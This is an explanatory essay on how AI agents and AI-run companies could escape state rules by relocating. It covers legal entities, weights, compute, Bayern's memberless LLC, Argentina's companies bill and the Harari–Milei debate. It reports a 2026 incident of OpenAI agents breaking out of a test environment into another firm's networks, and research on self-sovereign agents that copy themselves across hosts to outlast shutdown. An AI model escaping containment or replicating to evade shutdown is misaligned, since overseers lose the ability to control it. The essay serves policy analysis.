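# Regulatory arbitrage and jurisdiction shopping by AI agents

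## What it means for an AI agent to change jurisdiction

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it, without changing its substance. One common form is jurisdiction shopping, in which a person or firm chooses the state whose law will govern a company, asset or activity because that law is favourable. The practice is much older than software. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* gives the example of merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast, and compares their cargo to code and computation today.

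AI agents and their owners can also avoid a state's rules by moving to another jurisdiction. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending payments, signing up for services or running code. An AI-run company is a legal entity whose day-to-day decisions come from AI agents, with or without human owners. A government might limit either one with a licence, a cap on size, or a capital rule that requires the company to hold reserves against losses. These limits work only while the state that imposed them can enforce them against the agent or company. If the reserve costs a company several million dollars a year and a neighbouring state requires none, the owner has a reason to move the company there. A state that attracts foreign business by offering lighter rules, lower taxes or more secrecy than the states where the business takes place is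 usually called a haven.

How much the owner gains by leaving depends on what actually moves, because an AI business rarely has to move whole.

### Six layers that can sit in different countries

An AI business has at least six layers, and each of them can be in a different country from the rest.

- The legal entity is the company or trust that signs contracts and that a court can sue. Moving it mostly takes paperwork, and a permissive state may register one that AI agents run.
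- The human owners and staff have homes and passports. A state can fine or arrest the ones on its territory.
- The model weights are the file of learned numbers that constitutes a trained AI model. Whoever has the file and enough computing power can run the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file, so there may be nothing left to move.
- Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. It needs land and electricity, but a firm can rent it in another country.
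- The money includes bank balances, cryptocurrency wallets and incoming payments.
- The customers mostly stay where they are. A state can make market access, meaning permission to sell to them, conditional on obeying its rules.

In *Offshore* (2023), Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, described early on how these layers might be split between countries. He imagines a firm that wants to use an AI model without safeguards to write election misinformation and sell it to a political party in a neighbouring country. The firm's home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm that it licenses from a firm in Ireland. The training data comes from a country with weak privacy law, the data centre is leased in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. The home government then has very little to act on, apart from any owners or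 staff who still live in the country.

Nussbaum argues more broadly that AI will go offshore as finance did. Both industries move at electronic speed, both have assets that are hard to find or seize across borders, and investigators in both need help from several governments at once. Jurisdictions compete in the same way within countries, he says. Delaware attracts companies, South Dakota attracts trusts, and Wyoming attracts people who want to avoid taxes. He also points to shipowners, who register their ships in Panama or Liberia to escape costlier rules. If owners can do this with something as large and easy to track as a ship, he argues, it should be even harder to control who owns and runs a virtual asset.

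The comparison with finance seems right for the entity and the money. In his example, those two layers are offshore finance, which Bermuda and Guernsey already sell. The comparison is less convincing for compute, because a data centre needs a physical site and electricity, so a haven needs much more than a company registry to host one. Nussbaum conceded in 2023 that the most effective AI systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose from bad behaviour. His forecast depended on models becoming smaller and cheaper and spreading to less careful organisations.

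In his example, the political party that buys the misinformation is in the neighbouring country, whose government could prosecute it wherever the servers are. The firm's home country has the rule, but the firm has no customers there for the country to protect or cut off. So the state that wants to stop an activity may not be the one best placed to stop it, and the government of the better-placed state may not care, or may owe its majority to the party buying the misinformation.

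Some lawmakers have responded by tying their rules to the customer's location instead of the company's place of registration. California's AI laws work this way, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the European Union's AI Act, notes that some readers see the Act's territorial provisions as an attempt to stop developers escaping it by relocating themselves or their systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that providers of AI agents overwhelmingly serve more than one jurisdiction. A provider that re-registers in a haven will therefore usually still have customers in stricter jurisdictions, where rules of this kind can still apply to it.

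### Who does the moving

Discussions of AI "going offshore" tend to conflate three cases: a firm that relocates its AI business, an agent that picks jurisdictions for its owner, and an agent with no owner whom a court could hold to account. These cases differ greatly in how far each has developed in practice.

AI firms are already relocating. Manus, which sells a general-purpose AI agent, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened a probe shortly afterwards and ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that by early June 2026 Meta had barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems.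 In August Manus announced that it was becoming an independent business again. Having its headquarters in Singapore had not put Manus beyond the reach of China, the home of its developer, Butterfly Effect. Because the dispute concerned a sale and national security, it is better evidence of how far a former home state can reach than of why AI firms leave.

Agents that shop for jurisdictions on an owner's behalf exist mainly as separate working components, one of which is the legal search. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) formalizes the choice of where to incorporate a group of companies so that software can search the options. A user describes the starting position, for example a US parent company that owns a technology patent. Each later position records where every company in the group operates, which country manages it, which company is its parent, and who owns the intellectual property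 and who rents it from whom. An action, such as licensing the patent to a subsidiary, leads from one position to the next and includes a reference to the law that permits it. The study then measured how often various language models gave the correct answer. Its subtitle mentions assistants for legal policy, which suggests that the intended users want to find loopholes and close them, but a taxpayer could use the same search. Nussbaum expected many lawyers and consultants to do this work. If an agent can do it for the price of some computing time, small firms could afford structures that now suit mainly large ones.

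The other part is the ability to hold and spend money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that trade, sell analysis and launch crypto tokens, receive the income in their own wallets, and spend it on the computing that keeps them running. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, agents also use their earnings to breed successor agents. But a human principal usually holds the owner keys, sets the objective and takes the surplus. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a wallet automates an agent but leaves it just as dependent, since the operator can still shut down the model or the servers. Legally, such an agent is a tool, and the owner remains the person to sue.

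*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human participation. The paper sorts agents into four levels.

1. A human sponsor supplies the accounts and the compute, and can end the agent by withdrawing them.
2. The agent pays its own way, which requires expected revenue to at least equal the cost of running the model, tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts. It still depends on a particular host, which can switch it off whatever its bank balance.
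3. The agent copies itself to new hosts, and its line survives if new copies start up faster than others take them down.
4. The agent also rewrites its own strategies and code as platforms and markets change.

A firm that relocates leaves one country for another, but an agent at level three can copy itself and be in both. If a government removes every copy on its own territory, copies elsewhere can continue to replicate. For this reason, Qu and colleagues expect rules that attach to a location or a legal entity to become less effective.

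Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, and gave weak earning power as one reason. They cited a 2.5% success rate for leading agents on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. That figure dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about later models. Completing a project also doesn't guarantee a profit, and they point out that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks that count both revenue and running costs. They expect weak earning power to delay such agents but not rule them out, because an agent need only make a profit in a narrow line of work, or for some of the time, and running costs are falling.

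The closest thing to a real case is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal testing environment and entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay on the episode, calls those agents rogue but not sovereign. Their weights never left OpenAI's machines, they didn't try to obtain other compute, and someone could have unplugged the hardware as a last resort. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) similarly concluded on 9 October that AI systems have already broken into networks and out of containment, while full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps near. Hyperdimensional also calls ownerless agents inevitable, partly on the basis of conversations with people who say they intend to release them on purpose. Such people do seem to exist, but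 their intentions alone don't establish that the agents would earn enough to keep running.

An agent can also lack an accountable owner because its owner has hidden. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes an algorithm that files simple tax returns for the public. If nobody can trace who owns it, its income may go untaxed, and it can undercut rivals whose owners are known. Owners could therefore deliberately dissolve their ownership. Fagan thinks this isn't yet a significant problem, because owners typically identify themselves and take the profits. That may remain true for a while, since Qu and colleagues expect the early self-funding agents to share their earnings with their developers, and investigators could trace those payments.

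### Making rules, judging and enforcing

A government's legal power over any mover has three parts. Ryngaert (2014), in *Jurisdiction*, sets out the standard division into prescriptive, adjudicatory and enforcement jurisdiction. A summary of American doctrine from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes these, in order, as a country's power to make its law applicable to people and conduct, to subject people or things to the process of its courts, and to compel compliance or punish noncompliance.

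The power to make rules reaches furthest. According to provisions of the American *Restatement* reproduced in the open casebook H2O, international law lets a state regulate people, property and conduct on its territory, as well as conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect there. A state could therefore forbid unlicensed AI agents to trade with its residents, wherever the agents run. Its courts could often also hear a case about a violation, and give judgment against a Bermuda company even if it sent no lawyer.

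Once a court has ruled, the state usually cannot carry out the judgment beyond its own border. Its police cannot enter a data centre in Brazil and switch off a server, because only Brazil may use that kind of force there. Even gathering evidence abroad requires the host country's acquiescence or consent, and preferably its help, as the Congressional Research Service (2012) explains for American criminal investigations. Mutual legal assistance treaties make such help more routine, but a haven that profits from hosting the server has little reason to provide it quickly.

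The border matters much less when the important layers are in the country doing the regulating. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a US export-control directive, then in force, that required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. In effect, this disabled the models for all customers worldwide. The United States did not need foreign courts or police because it was giving an order to an American company. If the company, the weights and the servers had all been abroad, the US government could have issued the same directive but would have had to ask another government to enforce it.

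Enforcing a state's rules against people, firms or assets outside its territory, known as extraterritorial enforcement, therefore tends to be indirect. The state finds a person or asset still within its borders, such as a local customer, a bank account or a visiting director, and applies pressure there. Whether that pressure keeps a firm from leaving depends partly on whether the firm would lose more than it gained by moving.

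### When moving pays

The study *AI regulation* describes competition between regulators as a game with three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate. Companies then either adapt their products or try to evade the rules by arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. The possible outcomes include compliance, successful evasion, and a company's complete exit from the country.

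The company's choice in the middle step comes down to a simple rule. It should move if the compliance costs it saves exceed the cost of moving plus the expected loss from exclusion:

S > M + p × L

A firm gains by moving if S − M > pL, where S is the yearly saving on compliance, M is the yearly cost of moving, p is the chance that the home state shuts the firm out, and L is what the firm would then lose. Suppose S is $6 million, M is $1 million, and L is the $12 million of yearly profit that home customers bring in. Moving leaves the firm $5 million better off before it counts the risk of exclusion, so it moves unless p exceeds about 42% (5/12). At a 25% chance of exclusion, the expected loss is $3 million and the firm comes out $2 million ahead, but at 60% the expected loss is $7.2 million and it does better to stay.

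The threshold is (S − M) / L, and it moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Firm or agent | Saving | Moving cost | Home profit at stake | Moves if the chance of exclusion is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm above | $6m | $1m | $12m | below about 42% |
| Twice the home profit | $6m | $1m | $24m | below about 21% |
| A costlier move | $6m | $4m | $12m | below about 17% |
| Mostly foreign customers | $6m | $1m | $4m | anything, even 100% |
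| No home customers or assets | $6m | $1m | $0 | anything, even 100% |

A state with a large market can thus deter firms from leaving with a threat that it will probably not carry out. A state with a small market may fail to deter them even if its threat is certain to be carried out, and the firm with $4 million at stake would leave knowing that it would lose all of it. Assets count the same way as customers. If the home state could also seize property worth $8 million a year to the firm in the first row, the amount at stake would rise to $20 million and the threshold would fall to 25%.

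The rule assumes that the owner cares only about the average outcome, but a cautious owner would sometimes stay when the rule favors moving. It also treats the chance of exclusion as fixed, although a firm that grows after moving will probably attract more attention. The saving is the hardest input to estimate. A capital rule that binds only locally registered companies stops applying once the company re-registers, so the saving is real and lawful. A rule like California's depends on where the user is, so the firm saves nothing by moving unless it also stops complying and hopes that the state can do little about it. Selling in several markets also reduces the saving, because each has its own rules. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) lists higher compliance costs and uncertain liability among the effects of differing AI rules, and moving to a haven removes only those that depend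 on where the firm is registered.

For an agent with no customers or assets in the home state, L is zero, so the threat of exclusion drops out of the formula. The decision then depends only on whether the saving exceeds the cost of moving, which may be small for an agent that can already copy itself to a rented server. The home state may still have good reason to care, since the agent can harm residents who are not its customers. Qu and colleagues mention phishing and mass-produced spam as businesses that a profit-seeking agent might drift into.

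A government can still try to give such an agent something to lose. Qu and colleagues propose attaching legal obligations to the agent's funds, so that authorities could freeze or seize them. Hyperdimensional proposes giving each agent a persistent identity, freezing the assets of agents that commit crimes and shutting them out of the legitimate economy, while letting law-abiding agents trade. Either measure would make L positive again, but both depend on an exchange, cloud provider or bank that will act on a government's order, because a cryptocurrency wallet cannot be disabled at the protocol level. However, an agent that pays for its own computing has to keep spending, and every supplier it pays is in some country.

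## Registering an AI-run company in a permissive state

The legal entity is usually the cheapest part of an AI business to move. It is also very useful to an AI agent, which can't own a server or sign a lease in its own name. A company can do both, and whoever controls the company decides what it buys and signs. An owner who wants lighter rules needs one state that will register a company under software control, and other states that will treat it as an ordinary company.

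### Bayern's technique

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) argues that American law already lets software control a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first made this argument in 2014. It relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, normally risk only the money they put in. State laws let members run an LLC almost however they like, under a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern's technique for putting software in control of an LLC has four steps.

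1. A founder registers an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

The result is a company that owns the software and acts on its decisions. No court has to recognise the software as a person, because the company makes the contracts, owns the property and sues. The software doesn't have to be intelligent either. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, imagine a file-storage service that takes payment in cryptocurrency, rents space from providers such as Amazon and returns customers' files on request, all under fixed rules. The service would need some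 way to hire a lawyer, since a court can rule by default against a defendant who never answers a lawsuit. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer at the start.

An LLC of this kind is still subject to outside regulation, and the state that registered it can sue to dissolve it. But nobody inside the company has the legal power to overrule the software any more.

### Objections to its validity

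Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue once the founder, its only member, had withdrawn. Even if a literal reading of the statute allowed this, he thinks judges would stop it, as they stop other technical abuses, because it would so clearly violate the statute's intent and structure. Bayern also raises a possible objection, drawn from Lauren Scholz's work, that an operating agreement deferring to software in an open-ended way may be too indefinite to enforce. He answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a founder can make this one as definite as necessary.

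The statutes support Scherer less than one might expect. New York's LLC law refers to a period of 180 days without members, but also allows any other period that the operating agreement sets, as Bayern and colleagues point out. That wording supports Bayern, although a judge might well think that a period has to end.

Bayern also describes versions that avoid the problem. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so each still has a member. Delaware's corporation statute bars a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Or the LLC can keep human members under an operating agreement that makes it practically impossible for them to change anything, for example by requiring majorities they could never assemble. Bayern calls such hurdles "vetogates", a term from political science. Ordinary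 LLCs often deadlock by accident, so a court would have trouble telling a deliberate deadlock from an accidental one.

Scherer may be right about the memberless LLC in many states. His objection has much less force against the vetogate version, where the members remain but lack practical control. Bayern also needs the courts of only one state to accept the structure. A founder can then register there, and Bayern thinks other states would almost certainly recognise the company.

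### LoPucki's four claims

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's demonstration and was alarmed by it. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) defines its title term as legal entities with no human controllers and predicts that they will prosper first in crime and terrorism. An algorithm has no body to arrest and no fear of capture, and it can copy itself or sacrifice a copy. In one example, an entity behind an anonymous LLC matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. Registration gives such an algorithm an ordinary commercial identity, so people who deal with it can do so without learning that no human is in charge.

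LoPucki gives four reasons why governments would struggle to prevent this.

The opening claim, that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most entity forms in most countries, may be somewhat overstated, at least for companies without members. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware requires directors of corporations to be natural persons, an obstacle that LLCs don't face. In Germany, Bayern and colleagues explain, a person must form a limited company, but the company can later lose its only member, for instance by inheriting its own shares. The prevailing German opinion allows a memberless company only for a transitional period before dissolution, though some scholars think it is illegal and others think it can last indefinitely. One argument against permanence is that such a company has nobody to make decisions, but Bayern and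 colleagues reply that this argument is much weaker when software can make them.

LoPucki next claims that entities can change regulatory regimes quickly and easily by migrating. The third claim is that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register, and so cannot tell which ones have no human controller. When the article appeared, most American states sold anonymous entities.

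States compete to sell corporate charters, the documents that create companies, because registrations bring in fees and taxes. LoPucki argues that companies would rather have no regulation and can choose their regulator, so the competition ends in "no meaningful regulation at all". A state that banned algorithmic control would lose registrations to other states, and it couldn't identify companies that stayed and broke the ban. LoPucki therefore considers it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities.

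### The internal affairs rule and how a company moves

Charter competition works because of the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the state of registration governs relations among a company, its managers and its owners. Suppose an LLC registered in Wyoming does all its business in California, and someone disputes whether its software could validly approve the sale of its main asset. A California court would apply Wyoming law. But if the company defrauded a Californian customer, California could apply its own fraud law. It could also apply most of its own tax, licensing and safety rules to the company.

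Defenders of charter competition find this division reassuring because owners and managers chose to join the company and can protect their own interests. LoPucki replies that, besides governing relations among owners and managers, company law determines who may control a company, what the government and the public can find out about it, and how effectively police can investigate it. Outsiders have a stake in all three, and the company's choice of state can affect them without their consent.

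Changing a company's state of registration mostly involves filing paperwork. In a typical American conversion, the people with authority under the company's governing documents approve a plan, file it with the new state, and file a notice of departure with the old one. The company remains the same legal person, with the same contracts, property and debts. Where the law offers no direct conversion, the owners can usually set up a new company in the destination state and merge the old one into it. In a Bayern-style LLC, the operating agreement could let the software approve the move. Some countries also allow companies to transfer in from abroad on similar terms.

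The cost of moving, M in the earlier rule, can therefore be very small if only the legal entity moves, but the saving may be small too. The company keeps its old debts, and rules that depend on where its customers are will usually still apply. Some European countries have also traditionally looked at where managers run a company rather than where it is registered. That place is hard to identify for an AI-run company, because its decisions may come from rented servers in several countries on the same day.

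### Does charter competition improve the law?

Roberta Romano, then a law professor at Yale, gave the best-known defence of charter competition in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993). She argued that states are sensitive to investors' concerns because they want incorporation revenue. In her account, if a state's law lets managers exploit shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies registered there, which gives managers a reason to choose better law and states a reason to write it. Romano also credited competition with making company codes respond quickly to new business needs. LoPucki concedes that her view is dominant among academics.

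Critics doubt that states compete much for company registrations. Jonathan Macey, whom LoPucki cites, calls the market highly oligopolistic because Delaware dominates it. Delaware's position rests partly on specialist judges and a large stock of past decisions, which a new entrant can't copy quickly. This is some reason to doubt that a state hoping to attract AI-run companies could take much business from Delaware just by passing a permissive statute.

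Even if Romano is right about ordinary corporations, her argument covers only harms that investors care about. A memberless LLC has no investors to demand better law, and the people it defrauds aren't investors either. If an AI-run company raises outside money, its backers would probably want the power to replace an agent that was losing or stealing it, and might refuse to fund a company registered in a state that denied them that power. Charter competition could therefore work reasonably well for AI-run companies with investors but do nothing about the self-funded ones that worry LoPucki most.

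### Ownership registers and the American rollback

Since 2018, governments have tried to do what LoPucki called "virtually impossible", though to fight money laundering rather than to regulate AI. In 2021 the US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury starting in 2024. A beneficial owner was any individual who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25% of it. The exemption for large companies required, among other things, more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, so a company without employees could not use it.

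The Act avoided the problem of charter competition because its federal duty applied equally in Delaware and Wyoming, so a company could not escape it by moving between them. It also addressed part of the secrecy problem. A memberless LLC controlled by software would have had no obvious individual to name. Its controllers could have left the form empty, which might have drawn attention, or named someone falsely, which was a crime. However, the Act did not prohibit algorithmic control, and a willing human could still have posed as the controller.

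In March 2025 the Treasury removed most of the scheme with an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners. A company formed in Delaware now reported nobody, while one formed in Bermuda and registered to trade in New York still had to report its foreign owners. An owner who wanted to hide from the American government therefore had less reason to form a company abroad.

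The episode counts against the strong form of LoPucki's claim. Congress did impose a common rule, and competition between states did not make the later rollback unavoidable; it was a political choice. European governments have also kept ownership registers, although the EU's top court restricted public access to them in 2022. But no equivalent of Congress can bind both Delaware and Bermuda, so LoPucki's pessimism seems better founded for competition between countries. The rollback also shows that a common rule can disappear within about a year of taking effect.

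### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government wants its companies law to provide for software-run companies, which American law allows only by accident, if at all. On 29 May 2026 it sent the Argentine Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, describes two relevant changes. A company could do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without any employees, provided that it put the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a company form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold digital tokens instead of shares. A DAO runs under rules written in software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

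Several less publicised provisions would also matter to someone shopping for a jurisdiction. According to Marval, a company's bylaws could send internal disputes to arbitration and apply foreign law to them. Any type of company could have a single member, and single-member companies could own one another, which would make long chains of ownership easier to build. Public registries could not issue resolutions that restrict what the law allows or attach conditions to it, so a registrar who distrusted automated companies would have little power to add requirements.

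The bill keeps more humans than its publicity suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that a DAO would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. A human promoter would answer without limit for its obligations at formation. Articles 258 to 265 of the draft fill in some of the detail:

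- The DAO's administrators must be human, and the public registry must record their appointment and departure.
- The software must ensure that only people whose identity someone has already checked can acquire or transfer tokens.
- If a later change to the software removes those identity checks, the DAO dissolves.
- The DAO's own assets pay for harm that the software causes, and the administrators answer for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law or the bylaws.
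- Supervisors can demand information about how the technology works, but need a court order for parts that are trade secrets or protected intellectual property.

The promoter's liability for those early obligations ends once the DAO is properly registered, because the company then takes them over. A person harmed a year later would have a claim against the company's assets, and against an administrator only if that administrator had done something wrong.

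Accounts differ on how much human involvement the other form would require. The Next Web reports that shareholders would be optional and that AI agents could own a company. Marval mentions only that an automated company needs no employees, which is a much smaller change, since plenty of ordinary holding companies have none. The Next Web also cites legal commentary that directors would still be accountable for the AI systems they set up or oversee. On this evidence, the Argentine DAO would be stricter than Bayern's LLC, which has no human administrator and no identified members. An American LLC would better suit someone who mainly wanted to remove or hide the humans. Argentina would offer a statute that expressly permits automation, so a founder would not have to depend on how a court interprets an older one.

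Argentina's government openly wants this business. QOSHE's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (2026) describes the bill as part of President Javier Milei's plan to make the country the ideal destination for technology investment. Officials say the plan rests on no regulation of AI itself, the new company category and a low corporate tax rate, according to The Next Web. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that Paula Taddei Farfán, who helped present the bill to the Senate, listed easier investment and lower regulatory costs among its aims. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026).

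Opponents worry more about secrecy. Ricardo Nissen, who used to run the national companies inspectorate, told the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 11 August that the bill would turn companies into a trap for the benefit of the rich. La Prensa's *Senado* (2026) adds that in office he resisted an earlier simplified company form because he saw it as a tool for money laundering and tax evasion. A joint civil-society document, FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), calls the companies bill a vehicle that erases the trail. The DAO articles require identified members, so this seems fairer as a criticism of the single-member chains and weakened registries than of the AI provisions.

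The Senate committee's hearing on 24 June ended without the report needed for a floor vote, and the bill stalled until the government's allies revived it in August. On 19 August the committee was still hearing experts and had called another session for the following week, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). Registry officials from two provinces, La Pampa and La Rioja, objected that the bill encroached on provincial powers. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title refers to human responsibility and it includes provisions for identifying real owners.

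### Milei and Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked Argentina's plan in the Financial Times on 8 June 2026. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* summarises his warning that legal status would give non-human agents an all-purpose key. Milei replied on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). Harari and Milei disagree on five points.

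Harari and Milei disagree about who pays when an AI-run company causes harm. Harari argues that a company without a clearly accountable human leaves a gap in liability. Milei replies that if AI-run firms are riskier, the case for legal personality is stronger, because a company has a net worth that victims can claim against, which he prefers to "no protection at all". This is a reasonable point about an agent that nobody owns, but it is weaker when there are people behind the agent, since without a company they may be liable themselves. PYMNTS mentions a federal court in California that found a DAO could count as a general partnership, which would strip its members of limited liability. In their case, registering as a company would have reduced what a victim could collect. Milei's argument also depends on the company having assets, and an owner can leave it with very few by paying out the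 profits.

Harari also fears that AI will be especially good at finding loopholes. Milei answers that humans exploit loopholes too, that lawmakers can close them, and that nobody proposed abolishing corporations after the fraud at Enron. He adds that AI-run firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong. His reply doesn't address the possibility that agents will find loopholes much faster than legislatures close them, which would make the comparison with human managers much less reassuring.

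The sharpest exchange concerns punishment. In Milei's account, Harari says that AI may behave recklessly because no one can send it to prison, and also that an AI would do everything in its power to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei finds this contradictory because an agent that fears bankruptcy should obey the law and take fewer risks than a human executive. But both of Harari's claims can be true. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so an agent intent on saving it may gamble or cheat. And if the agent can move to a new company with a copy of its weights, it can survive bankruptcy, and the deterrent that Milei relies on largely disappears.

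The historical dispute began when Milei compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. According to The Next Web, Harari recalled that the company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia there and ruled the region as a private empire, and warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". Milei replies that the Dutch state gave the company sovereign powers, including military force and the right to make treaties, which no automated company would have. He seems right. He prefers the precedent of James Watt, whom the University of Glasgow sheltered while he worked on the steam engine. Milei credits the Industrial Revolution with raising world output roughly two-hundredfold, but accepts that it brought sorrows and that AI will require adjustments too.

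The last point is concentration of power. Milei expects AI to lower barriers to entry, making firms smaller and more numerous. He considers states a greater danger than companies because only states hold a monopoly of power. His view of firms is a market forecast, and legal personality would be compatible with either many small firms or a few large ones.

Neither side pays much attention to borders. Milei writes that Argentina could dissolve an automated company, attach its assets or hold it liable. Argentina can dissolve a company because it keeps the registry, but attaching assets is harder if the money is in a foreign bank and the servers are in a third country. Because Argentina advertises for foreign AI firms, it should expect many of the companies registered there to keep little else in the country. Their victims would often be abroad too, and Argentina would suffer little of the harm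 from weak supervision.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues would use legal personality for almost the opposite of what LoPucki fears. They propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own, to let courts establish which AI did what. This is difficult because agents copy themselves, split into swarms and vanish when a task ends, so a victim may have nothing left to sue.

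The proposal separates two kinds of identification. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must tie payments to a known customer. Thick identity identifies a lasting AI actor with coherent goals, so that a penalty can reach the agent that misbehaved and influence what it does next. Arbel and colleagues think courts will need both, because agents will sometimes do harm that their owners neither ordered nor could reasonably have prevented.

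An A-corp would supply thin identity through a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. An agent's act would legally count as the company's only if the agent used the certificate, and anyone could then trace the act to the owner.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from property. Agents need resources to pursue their goals, and the A-corp holds those resources. If an agent shares control with agents that have different goals, the money will go to those goals too, so it has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Over time, each A-corp should come to act like a single agent with something to lose. This is the least certain part of the proposal because it assumes that agents can judge one another's goals and keep impostors out.

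If a rival state offered the same legal personality without requiring an owner's name, owners who expect lawsuits would register there. Those who expect no trouble would lose little by registering an A-corp at home, so the strict state's registry would fill with the companies that least need watching. Arbel and colleagues consider voluntary adoption insufficient and discuss legal mandates, but owners could avoid a mandate that covers only locally registered companies by registering elsewhere.

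Thick identity might survive this competition better than thin identity. Even if a company is anonymous, its agents have reason to protect its property, and a court that can reach that property can punish them without knowing who owns the company. Thin identity fails once a state agrees not to record owners, unless other governments refuse to accept that state's companies.

Strict states could require companies to identify their owners when they transact, instead of when they register. A state could declare that contracts with its residents are enforceable only if the agent presents a certificate from a registry that identifies owners, and it could require banks and cloud providers to check the certificate. The internal affairs rule would not prevent this, since the requirement protects outsiders and does not regulate the company's internal arrangements. A digital certificate can also be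 checked at every payment, which was never practical with paper company records. An anonymous company could still hire an identified A-corp to deal on its behalf, but the A-corp's human owner would then have to answer for the deal.

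## Moving the software, the servers and the staff

Registering a company in Argentina or Bermuda does not move its software, servers or staff. If the home state regulates those, for instance by licensing the data centres that run AI agents, the owner has to move them too to avoid that regulation, and some are much harder to move than a company registration.

Model weights are the easiest part to move. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 13 minutes, and a 1-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Many agents have no weights of their own and send requests to a model that an AI company hosts. Their owners can move them by copying some code and stored memory, but the AI company can still cut them off wherever they run.

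Accounts are often harder to move than they look. Copying a password or an access key takes a second, but the bank or cloud provider that issued it decides whether it still works. The account also usually belongs to one company, so an owner who sets up a new company abroad has to open new accounts and pass the identity checks again. Crypto wallets are an exception, because whoever holds the key controls the money.

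The times below are rough estimates for a firm with money and no legal obstacles at the other end.

| What moves | Time | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and agent code | Minutes to hours | Network speed |
| A few rented servers | Minutes | Needing an account and a way to pay |
| Thousands of rented chips | Weeks to months | Scarce supply, contract talks, export licences |
| Bank and platform accounts | Days to weeks | Identity checks |
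| Engineers | Months | Visas, notice periods, people who refuse to go |
| A newly built data centre | A year or more | Land, electricity, chips |

An owner who wants to run an existing model for a modest number of customers could therefore leave within a day. A company that trains new models also needs engineers and many chips, but it can keep the engineers at home and rent the chips elsewhere, as Chinese labs have done. The home state will probably notice a large developer preparing to leave, but it may not learn that a small operator has left until after the operator's local servers shut down.

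### Copies that no state can recall

Copying a model's weights abroad leaves the original in place, so an owner can obey the law at home while the copy runs elsewhere. A court can order the owner to delete every copy and punish a refusal, but it can't reliably confirm that none is left, because a weights file contains no record of where its copies went.

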